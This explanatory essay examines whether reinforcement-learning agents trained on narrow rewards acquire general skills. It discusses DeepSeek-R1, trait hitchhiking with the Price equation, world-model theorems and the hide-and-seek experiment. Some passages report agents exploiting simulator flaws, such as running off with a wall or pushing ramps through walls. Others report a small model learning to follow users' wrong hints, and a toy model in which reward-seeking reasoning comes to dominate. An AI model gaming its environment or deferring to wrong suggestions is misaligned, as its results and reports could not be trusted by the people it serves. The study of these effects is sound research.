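# Do narrowly trained agents acquire general skills that were never rewarded?

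## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Does an artificial agent rewarded for only one thing also acquire general skills that were never rewarded? *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an apparent example. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model with a reward for correct final answers in a prescribed layout. As training went on, the model re-checked earlier steps and tried alternative methods more often in its solutions.

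People care about the answer because they often assume that a system built for one task can do only that task. Past systems supported this assumption. DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero trained separately on each game and could not play another without repeating the whole training (DeepMind, 2021). Some people regard narrow systems as a safe category of AI for this reason. The answer also matters to engineers, who rely on skills that nobody rewarded. According to *Hierarchical Kickstarting for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), developers rarely train agents on particular skills and usually train them on the final objective, hoping that they will learn useful skills along the way.

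### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner, called the agent, observes the state of its environment, acts, and receives a numerical reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards for getting a mug into the sink and negative ones for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. An episode is one self-contained run, such as a game or a trip through a maze.

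The agent's target is the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and usually counts later ones for less. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines it as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 39% of its full value; with $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for about 91%. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for opening a door and earns nothing for picking up the key. Fetching the key is worth nothing to the agent if $\gamma = 0$, but almost as much as opening the door if $\gamma$ is close to 1.

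The same chapter advises designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If capturing pieces were also rewarded, the program might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A designer who follows this advice deliberately leaves every intermediate skill unrewarded, and any program that learns to play well this way has some of those skills. Unrewarded skills are therefore expected, and the open question is whether they are general.

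Language models have a different starting point, a network called a base model, which has learned to predict text from a very large collection of it before any reward is used. Developers then train it further with supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), reinforcement learning, or both. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Earlier methods scored answers with a second network, the reward model. RLVR instead uses a program, which might compare a number with the known solution or run code on test cases.

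DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an example of this procedure. DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers and a program scored them. The algorithm then subtracted the average reward of the 16 answers from each answer's reward and divided the result by the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. This made answers that scored above the average more likely and those below it less likely. After 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 problems of the mathematics competition AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Such an update reinforces everything in a successful answer, including mannerisms that did not help solve the problem.

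### What "never rewarded" can mean

An agent can learn a skill that is never rewarded directly because the skill helps it earn the reward. Such skills are called instrumental. Examples are fetching a key needed to reach the reward, controlling the centre in chess, and re-checking a calculation, if doing so catches errors.

A behaviour can also spread because it tends to occur together with something that is rewarded. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this hitchhiking and compare it to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's breeding of silver foxes. Starting in 1959, Belyaev selected foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation. Each possible output had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. Some outputs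 also had a mark, which did not affect the reward but was more common on high-quality outputs. Training made the mark more common, but made it rarer when they reversed the correlation.

Outside a simulation, it is hard to know whether a trait helps or only accompanies one that does. Testing this requires changing the trait alone and seeing whether the reward changes. Soubki and colleagues offer the long-tailed widowbird as another case of hitchhiking, but an experiment of this kind suggests that the long tail is itself rewarded. In 1982, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to the tails of some males, and those males had more success in mating.

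Their experiment with a language model has a similar ambiguity. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with an answer suggested by a user, and they rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half of the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. When they were right 10% or 25% of the time, or when there were none, the effect stayed near zero. Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking, and it fits their definition, which requires only that the reward not target the trait. But a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a model that is weak at arithmetic would do better than guessing if it followed suggestions that are right half of the time. The habit therefore probably helped the model earn the reward.

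The remaining possibility, usually called elicitation, is that the skill was in the model before the reward training began and the training only made it appear more reliably. This possibility casts doubt on the DeepSeek case. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek had started, already showed a fair amount of self-reflection in its answers to 500 mathematics questions, with words such as "wait" and "aha". The paper also reports that more self-reflection in the trained model did not necessarily go with higher accuracy, so it is unclear whether the habit helps.

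Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait", which often introduces such second thoughts, through the training of openly released models. In OLMo-3, the word occurred at most 0.04 times per thousand tokens (word pieces) during the first and longest stage of text prediction. After a later stage, whose data included written-out reasoning, it occurred 4.03 times. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate to about 12.7 in a descendant of that model. The researchers also examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18 runs. The word is an imperfect measure of the skill, because a model can check its work without announcing it. However, other common openers such as "hmm"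 and "let me check" did not take its place.

### Four tests for a convincing case

A case for a general skill that the reward never paid for has to pass four tests:

1. The reward has no term for the skill.
2. The skill was absent or rare before the training.
3. A comparison agent, either untrained or trained on something else, lacks the skill.
4. The skill works on a task outside the training.

Checking whether a reward includes a term for a particular skill takes some care, because rewards often cover more than a short description of them suggests. DeepSeek's reward had two equally weighted parts, accuracy and format, and the format part rewarded the model for placing its reasoning between two markers. The model was therefore rewarded for writing out some reasoning, but not for re-checking it. For the later model DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in one language, so that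 model's consistency of language is not evidence of an unrewarded skill. Exploration also doesn't count as unrewarded when designers use intrinsic motivation, an added reward for novelty or surprise. Object handling does count in the hide-and-seek game in Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, because no part of the reward was given directly for it.

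When training starts from random parameters, any skill the agent ends up with must come from the training. With a language model, it is much harder to tell whether the skill was there beforehand, because an ability can be present without showing in the scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two checkpoints, or saved intermediate states, of OLMo models that both solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, one solved 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%. A behavior can also be so rare before training that it is hard to tell whether the training created it. In the one exception among the 18 runs that Kou and colleagues examined, the base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens and the trained model more than a hundred times as often. They still suspect that the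 habit was latent in the base model.

A comparison agent is necessary because a gain after training may not come from what was rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward checks, cites an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1. Someone who measured only before and after training would have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain to rewarding correct answers, although random rewards produced nearly three quarters as much. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, so a control run on one model family cannot replace a control on another.

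Psychologists have run into the same difficulty with people. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) pooled studies on whether chess lessons, music lessons and working-memory exercises improve children's cognitive and academic skills. The effects were small to moderate, and they were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those that gave the control group an activity of its own. *Up, down, and all around?* explains that an active control group rules out practice on the test and differences in motivation as explanations for any gains. Artificial agents raise a related problem, because almost any training in a simulated world may teach an agent to move about and avoid walls. An agent with equal training on a different reward is therefore a stricter comparison than an untrained one.

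Testing whether a skill is general requires tasks outside the training. An agent that seems to have learned to fetch keys may instead have learned to touch the yellow object in the corner before walking to the door. The two behaviours look the same in the training rooms and can be told apart only when the room or the task changes. The size of that change also matters. *Cognitive Training*, an article on training programmes for people, distinguishes near transfer, between closely related domains such as algebra and geometry, from far transfer, between loosely related ones such as algebra and Chinese. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer rarely occurs in people. Their finding doesn't establish anything about neural networks, but it is a reason not to treat near transfer as evidence of general skill.

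The outside task must also be new to the model, which for a language model means absent from the base model's training text. *Checking the Checkers* cites a measurement in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, suggesting that many had leaked into Qwen's training text. For *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers therefore trained the Qwen model on freshly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, while random rewards gave marginal, unstable gains or none. But Mao and colleagues obtained large gains from random rewards on synthetic problems too, in some runs from later checkpoints, so leaked problems cannot fully explain such gains, and a fresh test still needs the control.

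By these standards, the re-checking in DeepSeek's model passes on the reward but fails the requirement that the skill be absent before training. Most single studies miss at least one standard, and which one they miss depends on the kind of evidence. Theory can establish when a reward for one thing makes another skill worth having, but not whether training will produce that skill. Experiments in simulated worlds can best support claims about cause, because the experimenters write the reward, start from random parameters and can train as many comparison agents as their budget allows, but the worlds are simple. Studies of the insides of trained networks can reveal a map or a plan that behaviour alone would not prove, though finding one does not show that the network uses it. Training a language model in one domain and testing it in others measures transfer directly, but the base model's training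 text has usually covered those other domains, and only a close comparison of the model before and after can separate a new skill from an elicited one. Reports from the developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, show what appears at the largest scale, but they seldom include a control, and outsiders can rarely inspect the full reward.

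## Why a reward for one thing can produce other skills

Suppose that an agent in a maze receives 1 for opening a locked door and 0 for everything else. The key lies in another room, and the payment comes on the fourth step after the agent picks it up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return of an agent that has just picked up the key is

$$G_t = 0 + 0.9 \cdot 0 + 0.9^2 \cdot 0 + 0.9^3 \cdot 1 \approx 0.73$$

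An agent with no key and no way to get one has a return of 0, even at the door. Holding a key is worth 0.73, although the reward has no term for keys.

The same reasoning applies to positions before the key. The value of a position is the reward on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the position after it, so a position one step from the key has a value of about 0.66, and one twenty steps away has a value of about 0.09. Anything that makes the agent more likely to reach the key, such as remembering where it was or searching the rooms in a sensible order, therefore raises the expected return. How much these skills raise it depends on the discount factor and the other rewards available. If an agent twenty steps from the key were right beside an exit that gave a reward of 0.1 and ended the episode, it would do better to leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, the trip to the key and the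 door would have a value of 0.79, and the agent would do better to make the trip.

These figures assume an agent that goes on to open the door once it has the key. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so its first success depends on happening to pick up the key and reach the door in the same episode. If the agent has four possible moves and only one sequence of ten moves works, that happens about once in a million episodes. With a sequence of twenty moves, it happens about once in a trillion. Most mazes have more than one route, so the odds are usually better, but they still fall steeply with distance. Until the first success, every episode earns 0, and training cannot reinforce fetching the key. The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the same weakness. If all 16 answers to a question were wrong, none was better than average, and the model learned nothing from the question.

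Designers can get around this by adding a small reward for picking up the key or visiting new places, but then the skill itself is being rewarded. They can also start from a network that already sometimes does the right thing, which is one reason gains in language models depend so heavily on the base model.

### The hypothesis that reward is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from keys to intelligence as a whole. They proposed that intelligence and the abilities that go with it can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. Their main example is a squirrel that minimises hunger. To do this well, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It also needs some social intelligence to protect its stores by bluffing about where they are. A kitchen robot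 rewarded for cleanliness would similarly need to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, and it might do better if it could predict a mess from a conversation or persuade small children to make less mess.

Silver and colleagues argued that the same abilities would arise under many different rewards, as long as the environment was rich enough. Whether a squirrel maximised its survival time or minimised its pain, it would have to see, move and handle objects. Their claim is stronger than saying that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding it. On their view, the environment determines most of the skills, and the choice of reward matters less.

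If this hypothesis is right, one of the controls from the previous section, an agent trained in the same world on a different reward, becomes harder to interpret. The two agents should end up with many of the same skills, so finding no difference between them could mean that both learned general skills that neither was rewarded for. Showing that the skills came from training still requires a comparison with an untrained agent.

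Part of the hypothesis is close to true by definition. If no agent can earn the maximum reward in an environment without a certain ability, then an agent that earns the maximum has that ability. Whether trial-and-error learning will ever produce such an agent is an empirical question, and Silver and colleagues present their answer as a conjecture. They give no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which it fails. They also write that learning from a very long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. This is the same difficulty as with the key and the door, though a hungry squirrel avoids it because it gets feedback every time it eats.

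Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, which received a reward of 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In Go, it learned new opening sequences, balanced influence against territory and played safe when ahead. In chess, the same method learned to take account of king safety and the mobility of pieces. None of these skills was rewarded directly. But AlphaZero's designers had built in a procedure for searching ahead, so its planning did not come from the reward, and each of the other skills applies to a single board game. Silver and colleagues describe their examples as far narrower than the environments that animals face.

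Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He complained that Silver and colleagues offered no specific evidence and kept pointing out that the observed solutions were consistent with the problem having been solved. This is a fair objection to the squirrel example, which could not have counted against the hypothesis because someone can think of a way in which almost any ability might have helped an animal to eat. The objection is less fair to the AlphaZero example, because AlphaZero's reward is known exactly and experts could examine its skills.

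Other critics objected to using a single number as the reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) made this case with a focus on safety in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, and the journal reply *Scalar reward is not enough* discusses vector rewards, which keep a separate number for each objective. Silver and colleagues had argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. This dispute is mostly about whether a reward can express everything people want from an agent. It does not settle whether an agent trained on a single number will pick up skills that were never rewarded.

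### What an agent with many goals must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned a world model, an internal representation that can be used to predict the effects of actions. Researchers have long disputed whether agents need one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without explicit representations of the world, because an agent can always observe the world directly.

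The theorem applies to simple environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent observes the state completely and can get from any state to any other. The probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, written $P_{ss'}(a)$, never changes. A world model has to get these transition probabilities right.

The agent chooses its actions based on its observations and a goal it is given. The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, on the next step, or eventually. Richens and colleagues combine these into sequences of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, and into alternatives, where completing either of two sequences is enough. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. In their example, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer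 and report the fault.

They also assume that the agent is reasonably good at this. For every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must satisfy

$$P(\text{success}) \geq (1-\delta) \times P(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

The number $\delta$ is the largest permitted shortfall, and a guarantee of this form is called a regret bound. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time. There is no assumption about how the agent was built or trained, or about whether its preferences are rational.

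The proof infers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. If the maintenance robot sets off to find the engineer, its chance of completing the repair is probably lower than its chance of finding the engineer. One such choice reveals little, but a series of well-chosen alternatives can reveal a good deal. As a simplified example, suppose that an agent slips with probability 0.3 when it steps north from a certain square, and that it has to make the step ten times. It must commit in advance to one of two goals: to slip at most $k$ times, or to slip more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 2, the second goal has a probability of 0.62, so a good agent chooses it. When $k$ is 3, the first goal has a probability of 0.65, so a good agent chooses that one instead. An agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must make these choices, because the worse option would leave it far more than 10% below the best possible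 result.

An observer who sees the choice switch between 2 and 3 can conclude that the agent slips on roughly a quarter or a third of its steps. With a hundred steps, the switch comes between 29 and 30, and the estimate is much more precise. The observer can work this out from the agent's policy alone, without needing to see the agent slip. The estimate depends on the assumptions that the agent can return to the square for each attempt and that the probability of slipping stays the same throughout.

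In the general case, the error of the recovered model $\hat{P}$ obeys

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.75 at depth 2, which is too loose a bound to be useful. The bound falls to 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. Depth affects the bound more than the agent's reliability does here. Even with $\delta = 0.5$, where the agent may fall short of the best possible by half, the error is at most 0.07 at depth 201. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model to have a fair chance of completing long sequences of sub-goals.

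The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound at depth 201 and $\delta = 0.1$ is about 0.003, or three times the probability, so the agent could be quite wrong about the transition and still meet the standard.

When $n$ is 1, the formula divides by zero and gives no bound. Richens and colleagues showed that this is a real exception, not just a quirk of the proof. They proved that even a perfect policy for a myopic agent, whose goals must all be met immediately after the first action, places no limits on any individual transition probability. Such an agent need not have a world model. This resembles the case of $\gamma = 0$, in which the key is worth nothing.

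They also tested the method in a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. At every depth, the agents failed completely at some goals, so no useful regret bound held for them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work in practice, though an environment of 20 states is a very small test.

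Richens and colleagues point out that a similar earlier result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), proves much less than people often claim. People often cite it as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Under the theorem's assumptions, a controller must respond to each state in a fixed way, and the "model" is just this mapping from states to actions, so even a controller that did the same thing in every state would count as having one.

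Taken at face value, the theorem applies very little to an agent with a narrow objective. It starts from an agent that can already pursue many goals on request, and an agent trained to reach one exit in one fixed maze may have learned only a list of turns. However, the proof needs only a small set of $n$ simple either-or goals, rather than all the goals up to depth $n$, and Richens and colleagues think that many other sets would also work. An agent therefore cannot master certain small collections of simple tasks without learning enough about its environment to achieve, in principle, any other goal there. This is a reason to expect general knowledge from fairly narrow training, as long as the training covers several goals and requires the agent to look more than one step ahead.

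An agent may still be unable to use the information in its policy. Finding a good route to a new goal from a world model takes planning, and the theorem does not show that the agent plans. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks contain usable maps and plans. Richens and colleagues also leave open what an agent must learn when it can observe only part of its surroundings, which is the usual situation outside simulations.

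The theorem is also limited to new goals in a familiar environment. For new environments, Richens and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, which showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model. Adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always go on together. An agent can predict both perfectly and achieve every goal that involves them without learning which one sets off the other. If someone then disconnects the lamp, the agent cannot tell whether the buzzer will still sound. Success at new goals is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than success in changed surroundings.

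### How selection spreads a trait

Arguments from usefulness concern what a successful agent needs, but they do not describe how training changes an agent. A training step makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Soubki and colleagues, whose simulation of hitchhiking appeared in the previous section, worked out how such a step changes the frequency of any trait, useful or not. Their result has the same form as George Price's 1970 equation for how gene frequencies change under natural selection.

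Let $s(x,a)$ be a score for how strongly answer $a$ to prompt $x$ shows the trait. For re-checking, the score could be 1 if the answer contains a second look at an earlier step and 0 if it does not. The trait level $T_t$ is the average score at training step $t$, with each answer counted according to its probability. The weight

$$\omega_t(x,a) = \frac{\Pr_{t+1}(x,a)}{\Pr_t(x,a)}$$

is the factor by which the training step changes the probability of an answer. A weight of 1.2 means that the answer has become 20% more likely. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the step, so the average weight under the old probabilities is exactly 1.

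Suppose first that the score of a given answer stays fixed. The new trait level is the average of the scores under the new probabilities, which equals the average of $\omega_t s$ under the old ones. The change is therefore

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[s]$$

Because $\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t] = 1$, multiplying the last term by it changes nothing:

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s] - \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t]\,\mathbb{E}_t[s] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s)$$

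A trait becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to gain probability, and less common if they tend to lose it. If the score of a given answer can itself change by some amount $\Delta s_t$, the equation gets a second term:

$$\Delta T_t = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t, s_t) + \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\, \Delta s_t]$$

The covariance is called the selection term, and the added term the transmission term. The transmission term is zero for traits visible in the text, because an answer that re-checks a step does so no matter which version of the model wrote it. It may not be zero for traits measured inside the network, because training can change how the network represents the same text.

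For example, an agent might choose among 100 equally likely answers, half of them correct. The trait appears in 40 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so its level is 0.50. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and that of each wrong answer by 0.8.

| Answers | Number | With the trait | Weight | With the trait after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 40 | 1.2 | 48 |
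| Wrong | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 1.0 on average | 56 |

The trait rises from 0.50 to 0.56 even though the training step rewarded only correctness. If the trait had appeared in 10 correct and 40 wrong answers, it would have fallen to 0.44, and with 25 of each, it would have stayed at 0.50.

If we repeat this step, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, the trait reaches 0.62 after the second step and keeps rising. It cannot rise above 0.80, its share among the correct answers, because once the wrong answers have disappeared, all the remaining answers are rewarded equally. In this simplified setting, the trait spreads only because it accompanies correct answers. In a real network, answers also share parameters, so strengthening one changes the probability of others that training never sampled.

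Selection can make a trait more common only if some answers have it and others don't. If no answer has the trait, or every answer does, its covariance with anything is zero. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, but a behaviour that occurs once in a million answers will hardly ever appear among the handful that training samples for each question. This fits the finding by Kou and colleagues that the word "wait" stayed nearly absent in 17 of 18 training runs whose base models had hardly used it.

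### Tests of the equation

Soubki and colleagues first checked the equation in their simulation, which had 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each and was small enough to calculate everything exactly. They varied how common the mark was at the start and how closely it correlated with quality, and trained each version for 2,000 steps. The sum of the covariances reproduced the measured trait level in every version. The simulation could not have refuted the equation, which follows from the definitions alone, but it confirms that they calculated correctly and shows what hitchhiking looks like.

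A language model has too many possible answers to list, so the covariance has to be estimated from a sample. Soubki and colleagues tested whether such estimates are accurate enough to be useful in the arithmetic experiment from the previous section, in which a half-billion-parameter model could pick up the habit of following a user's hints. They trained the model with hints that were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, and also without hints. Each condition was run three times, with 100 updates per run, 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

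To measure the habit, they gave the model 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They counted how often the model chose a wrong answer when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that answer when the hint suggested something else. This separates the hint's influence from the model's ordinary mistakes. To estimate the change, they took answers from the model just before each update and calculated how much more or less likely the update made those answers. Averaged over the three runs, the estimated and measured changes at the end of training differed by less than 0.033 in every condition.

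The sign of the covariance may explain why the model picked up the habit only when the training hints were right at least half of the time. Suppose a model can only guess among the four options. If the hints are right 50% of the time, an answer that follows the hint is correct with probability 0.50, against 0.17 for any other answer. If they are right 25% of the time, both probabilities are 0.25, so following the hint earns no more reward than choosing another answer. At 10%, following the hint is worse, with a probability of 0.10 against 0.30.

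In their last experiment, Soubki and colleagues studied traits inside the network. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems, with a reward for correct answers. To describe the activity in the network's twelfth layer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity into separate features. They chose 15 of the 32,768 features to follow. Before training, five of these correlated most strongly with reward, five correlated most strongly with failure, and five had almost no correlation with either.

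Over 20 training steps, features associated with reward generally became more active and features associated with failure generally became less active, while unrelated features mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened within the first three to five steps, although the model's accuracy kept improving after that. The correlation between the estimated and measured change per step was 0.98, and the slope was 1.02. A slope of 1 would mean that the estimates were also the right size.

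This close agreement depended on training only the layers after the twelfth. Training changed which texts the model wrote, but the twelfth layer always responded to a given text in the same way, so the transmission term was zero. The researchers note that freezing layers may be impractical in realistic training. They also did not identify what the 15 features stood for, so the experiment shows that one can track internal traits during training, but not that any of those traits was a skill.

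### From bookkeeping to prediction

The Price equation can be used to trace where a change in a trait came from after a training step. Calculating the weights for that step requires the model from after the step, and by then one could also measure the trait directly. Soubki and colleagues state that the equation does not forecast the course of training, which would require further assumptions about how the weights change from step to step.

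The equation also does not distinguish a trait that helps from one that only accompanies success. In the example with 100 answers, the trait might be re-checking, which catches errors and so makes answers correct. It might equally be a habit of numbering the steps, which careful answers happen to share. The table and the rise to 0.56 would be the same in both cases. Telling them apart would take an experiment like Andersson's with the widowbirds' tails. The difference matters for whether a skill is general, because re-checking that catches errors in arithmetic may also catch them in other work, while numbering steps, if it never helped with arithmetic, will not help on a new task.

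Researchers at the safety organisation Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, have since studied the causes of such changes. Their paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing which pressures in training make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training procedures. The researchers are mainly concerned with harmful traits. If developers knew which pressure was spreading one, they could change that pressure instead of suppressing the trait afterwards. The researchers also hope that measurements will help settle arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

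Predicting which trait training will favour requires stronger assumptions. *Physics of RL* offers a toy model of when training favours reasoning about how to obtain reward over behaviours that earn reward without it. In this model, more varied training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start. The rarer it is, the more varied the training must be, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line when initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales.

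A small calculation shows how variety could have this effect on general skills more broadly. In this example, training rotates through ten kinds of task. A shortcut works on only one kind, while a general habit works equally well on all ten. Each success multiplies an approach's odds by 1.2. After 50 updates, the odds of the general habit have grown about 9,100-fold and those of the shortcut about 2.5-fold. The habit would now be ahead even if it had started out a thousand times rarer than the shortcut. If all 50 updates had used the one kind of task on which the shortcut works, both would have grown by the same factor, and the habit would still be a thousand times rarer.

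Training on a single narrow task gives a general skill no advantage over a shortcut that works just as well on that task. The general skill has an advantage only when the task varies too much for the shortcut to work. For example, an agent that needs a key to open a door can memorise a route if the key is always in the same corner, but it has to learn to search if the key is in a different place each episode.

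## Tool use that emerged from a game of hide-and-seek

A designer can make a shortcut useless by moving the key every episode. An opponent that is also learning has a similar effect, because the task changes whenever the opponent improves. Baker and colleagues tested how much agents can learn this way in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Their agents learned to build forts, to use ramps to climb into them and to put the ramps out of the other team's reach, although they were never rewarded for handling objects. Researchers were still comparing new results with this experiment in October 2026.

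### The game and its reward

The game takes place in a physics simulator. The arena has fixed walls and rooms, along with boxes and ramps that the agents can move. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. Each agent can move around the floor, turn, grab the nearest object so that it moves with the agent, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The agents receive the positions and velocities of objects and other players that are in front of them and in their line of sight, rather than camera images.

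An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96 steps (40%), the seekers cannot move and nobody earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena. On each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders receive +1 if they are all out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite.

Moving a box becomes valuable in the same way as fetching a key. Blocking a doorway during the preparation time earns no immediate reward, but if it keeps the seekers out, it can change up to 144 later rewards from −1 to +1.

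The reward has one other term, a penalty for going too far outside the play area. Dharna and colleagues, who collected accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, report that the arena had no boundary in an early version, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The hide-and-seek researchers responded by enclosing the play area and adding the penalty. The penalty discourages one way of winning but does not reward any skill with objects, so the case still passes the first of the four tests. It also passes the second, because the networks started from random parameters.

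### How each team's success changes the task

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. When an agent trains alone, nothing pushes it to improve once it has mastered its task. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) explains that several learning agents keep pushing one another to adapt, which creates an autocurriculum, a series of lessons that nobody designed. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) point out in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* that self-play also gives an agent an opponent of about the same strength, which is neither hopelessly hard nor trivially easy to beat, whatever level the agent has reached.

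The covariance from the previous section explains why the agents learn skills in a certain order. While the hiders are running around in the open, a seeker gains nothing by carrying a ramp, so training does not favour it. Once the hiders sit behind locked boxes, a seeker that happens to use a ramp to get over the wall gets more reward than one that does not, and ramp carrying starts to spread.

Self-play can also produce an agent that beats only its current opponent and has forgotten how to beat earlier ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this weakness famous. Bansal and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents for simulated sumo wrestlers. Wrestlers that always trained against the latest version of their opponent did worst, and mixing in older versions helped.

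### Six stages of strategy

Baker and colleagues identified six stages in the agents' play. The episode counts run from the start of training.

| Stage | Reached after about | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | The start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 2. Forts | 25 million episodes | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| 3. Ramps | 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and climb over the wall |
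| 4. Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| 5. Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box and ride it to the fort |
| 6. Full defence | Later still | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their fort |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, since it seemed to leave the seekers with no tools. Box surfing is possible because the simulator lets an agent apply a force to itself even when it is not standing on the floor, so an agent that stands on a box and grabs it can move the box along. OpenAI, the company behind the experiment, says the researchers had not known that their environment allowed some of the strategies that emerged. Dharna and colleagues describe another such strategy, in which hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle to make it pass through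 the wall and leave the play area.

Training favoured whatever worked in the simulator, whether or not it would have worked elsewhere. Box surfing is an instrumental skill, but it would be useless in a world where an agent cannot push a box while standing on it. How clever a behaviour looks is therefore a poor guide to how general it is.

The fifth stage began 270 million episodes after the fourth. Anyone who had stopped the experiment between the two would have reported four stages and might reasonably have concluded that the agents would develop no new strategies.

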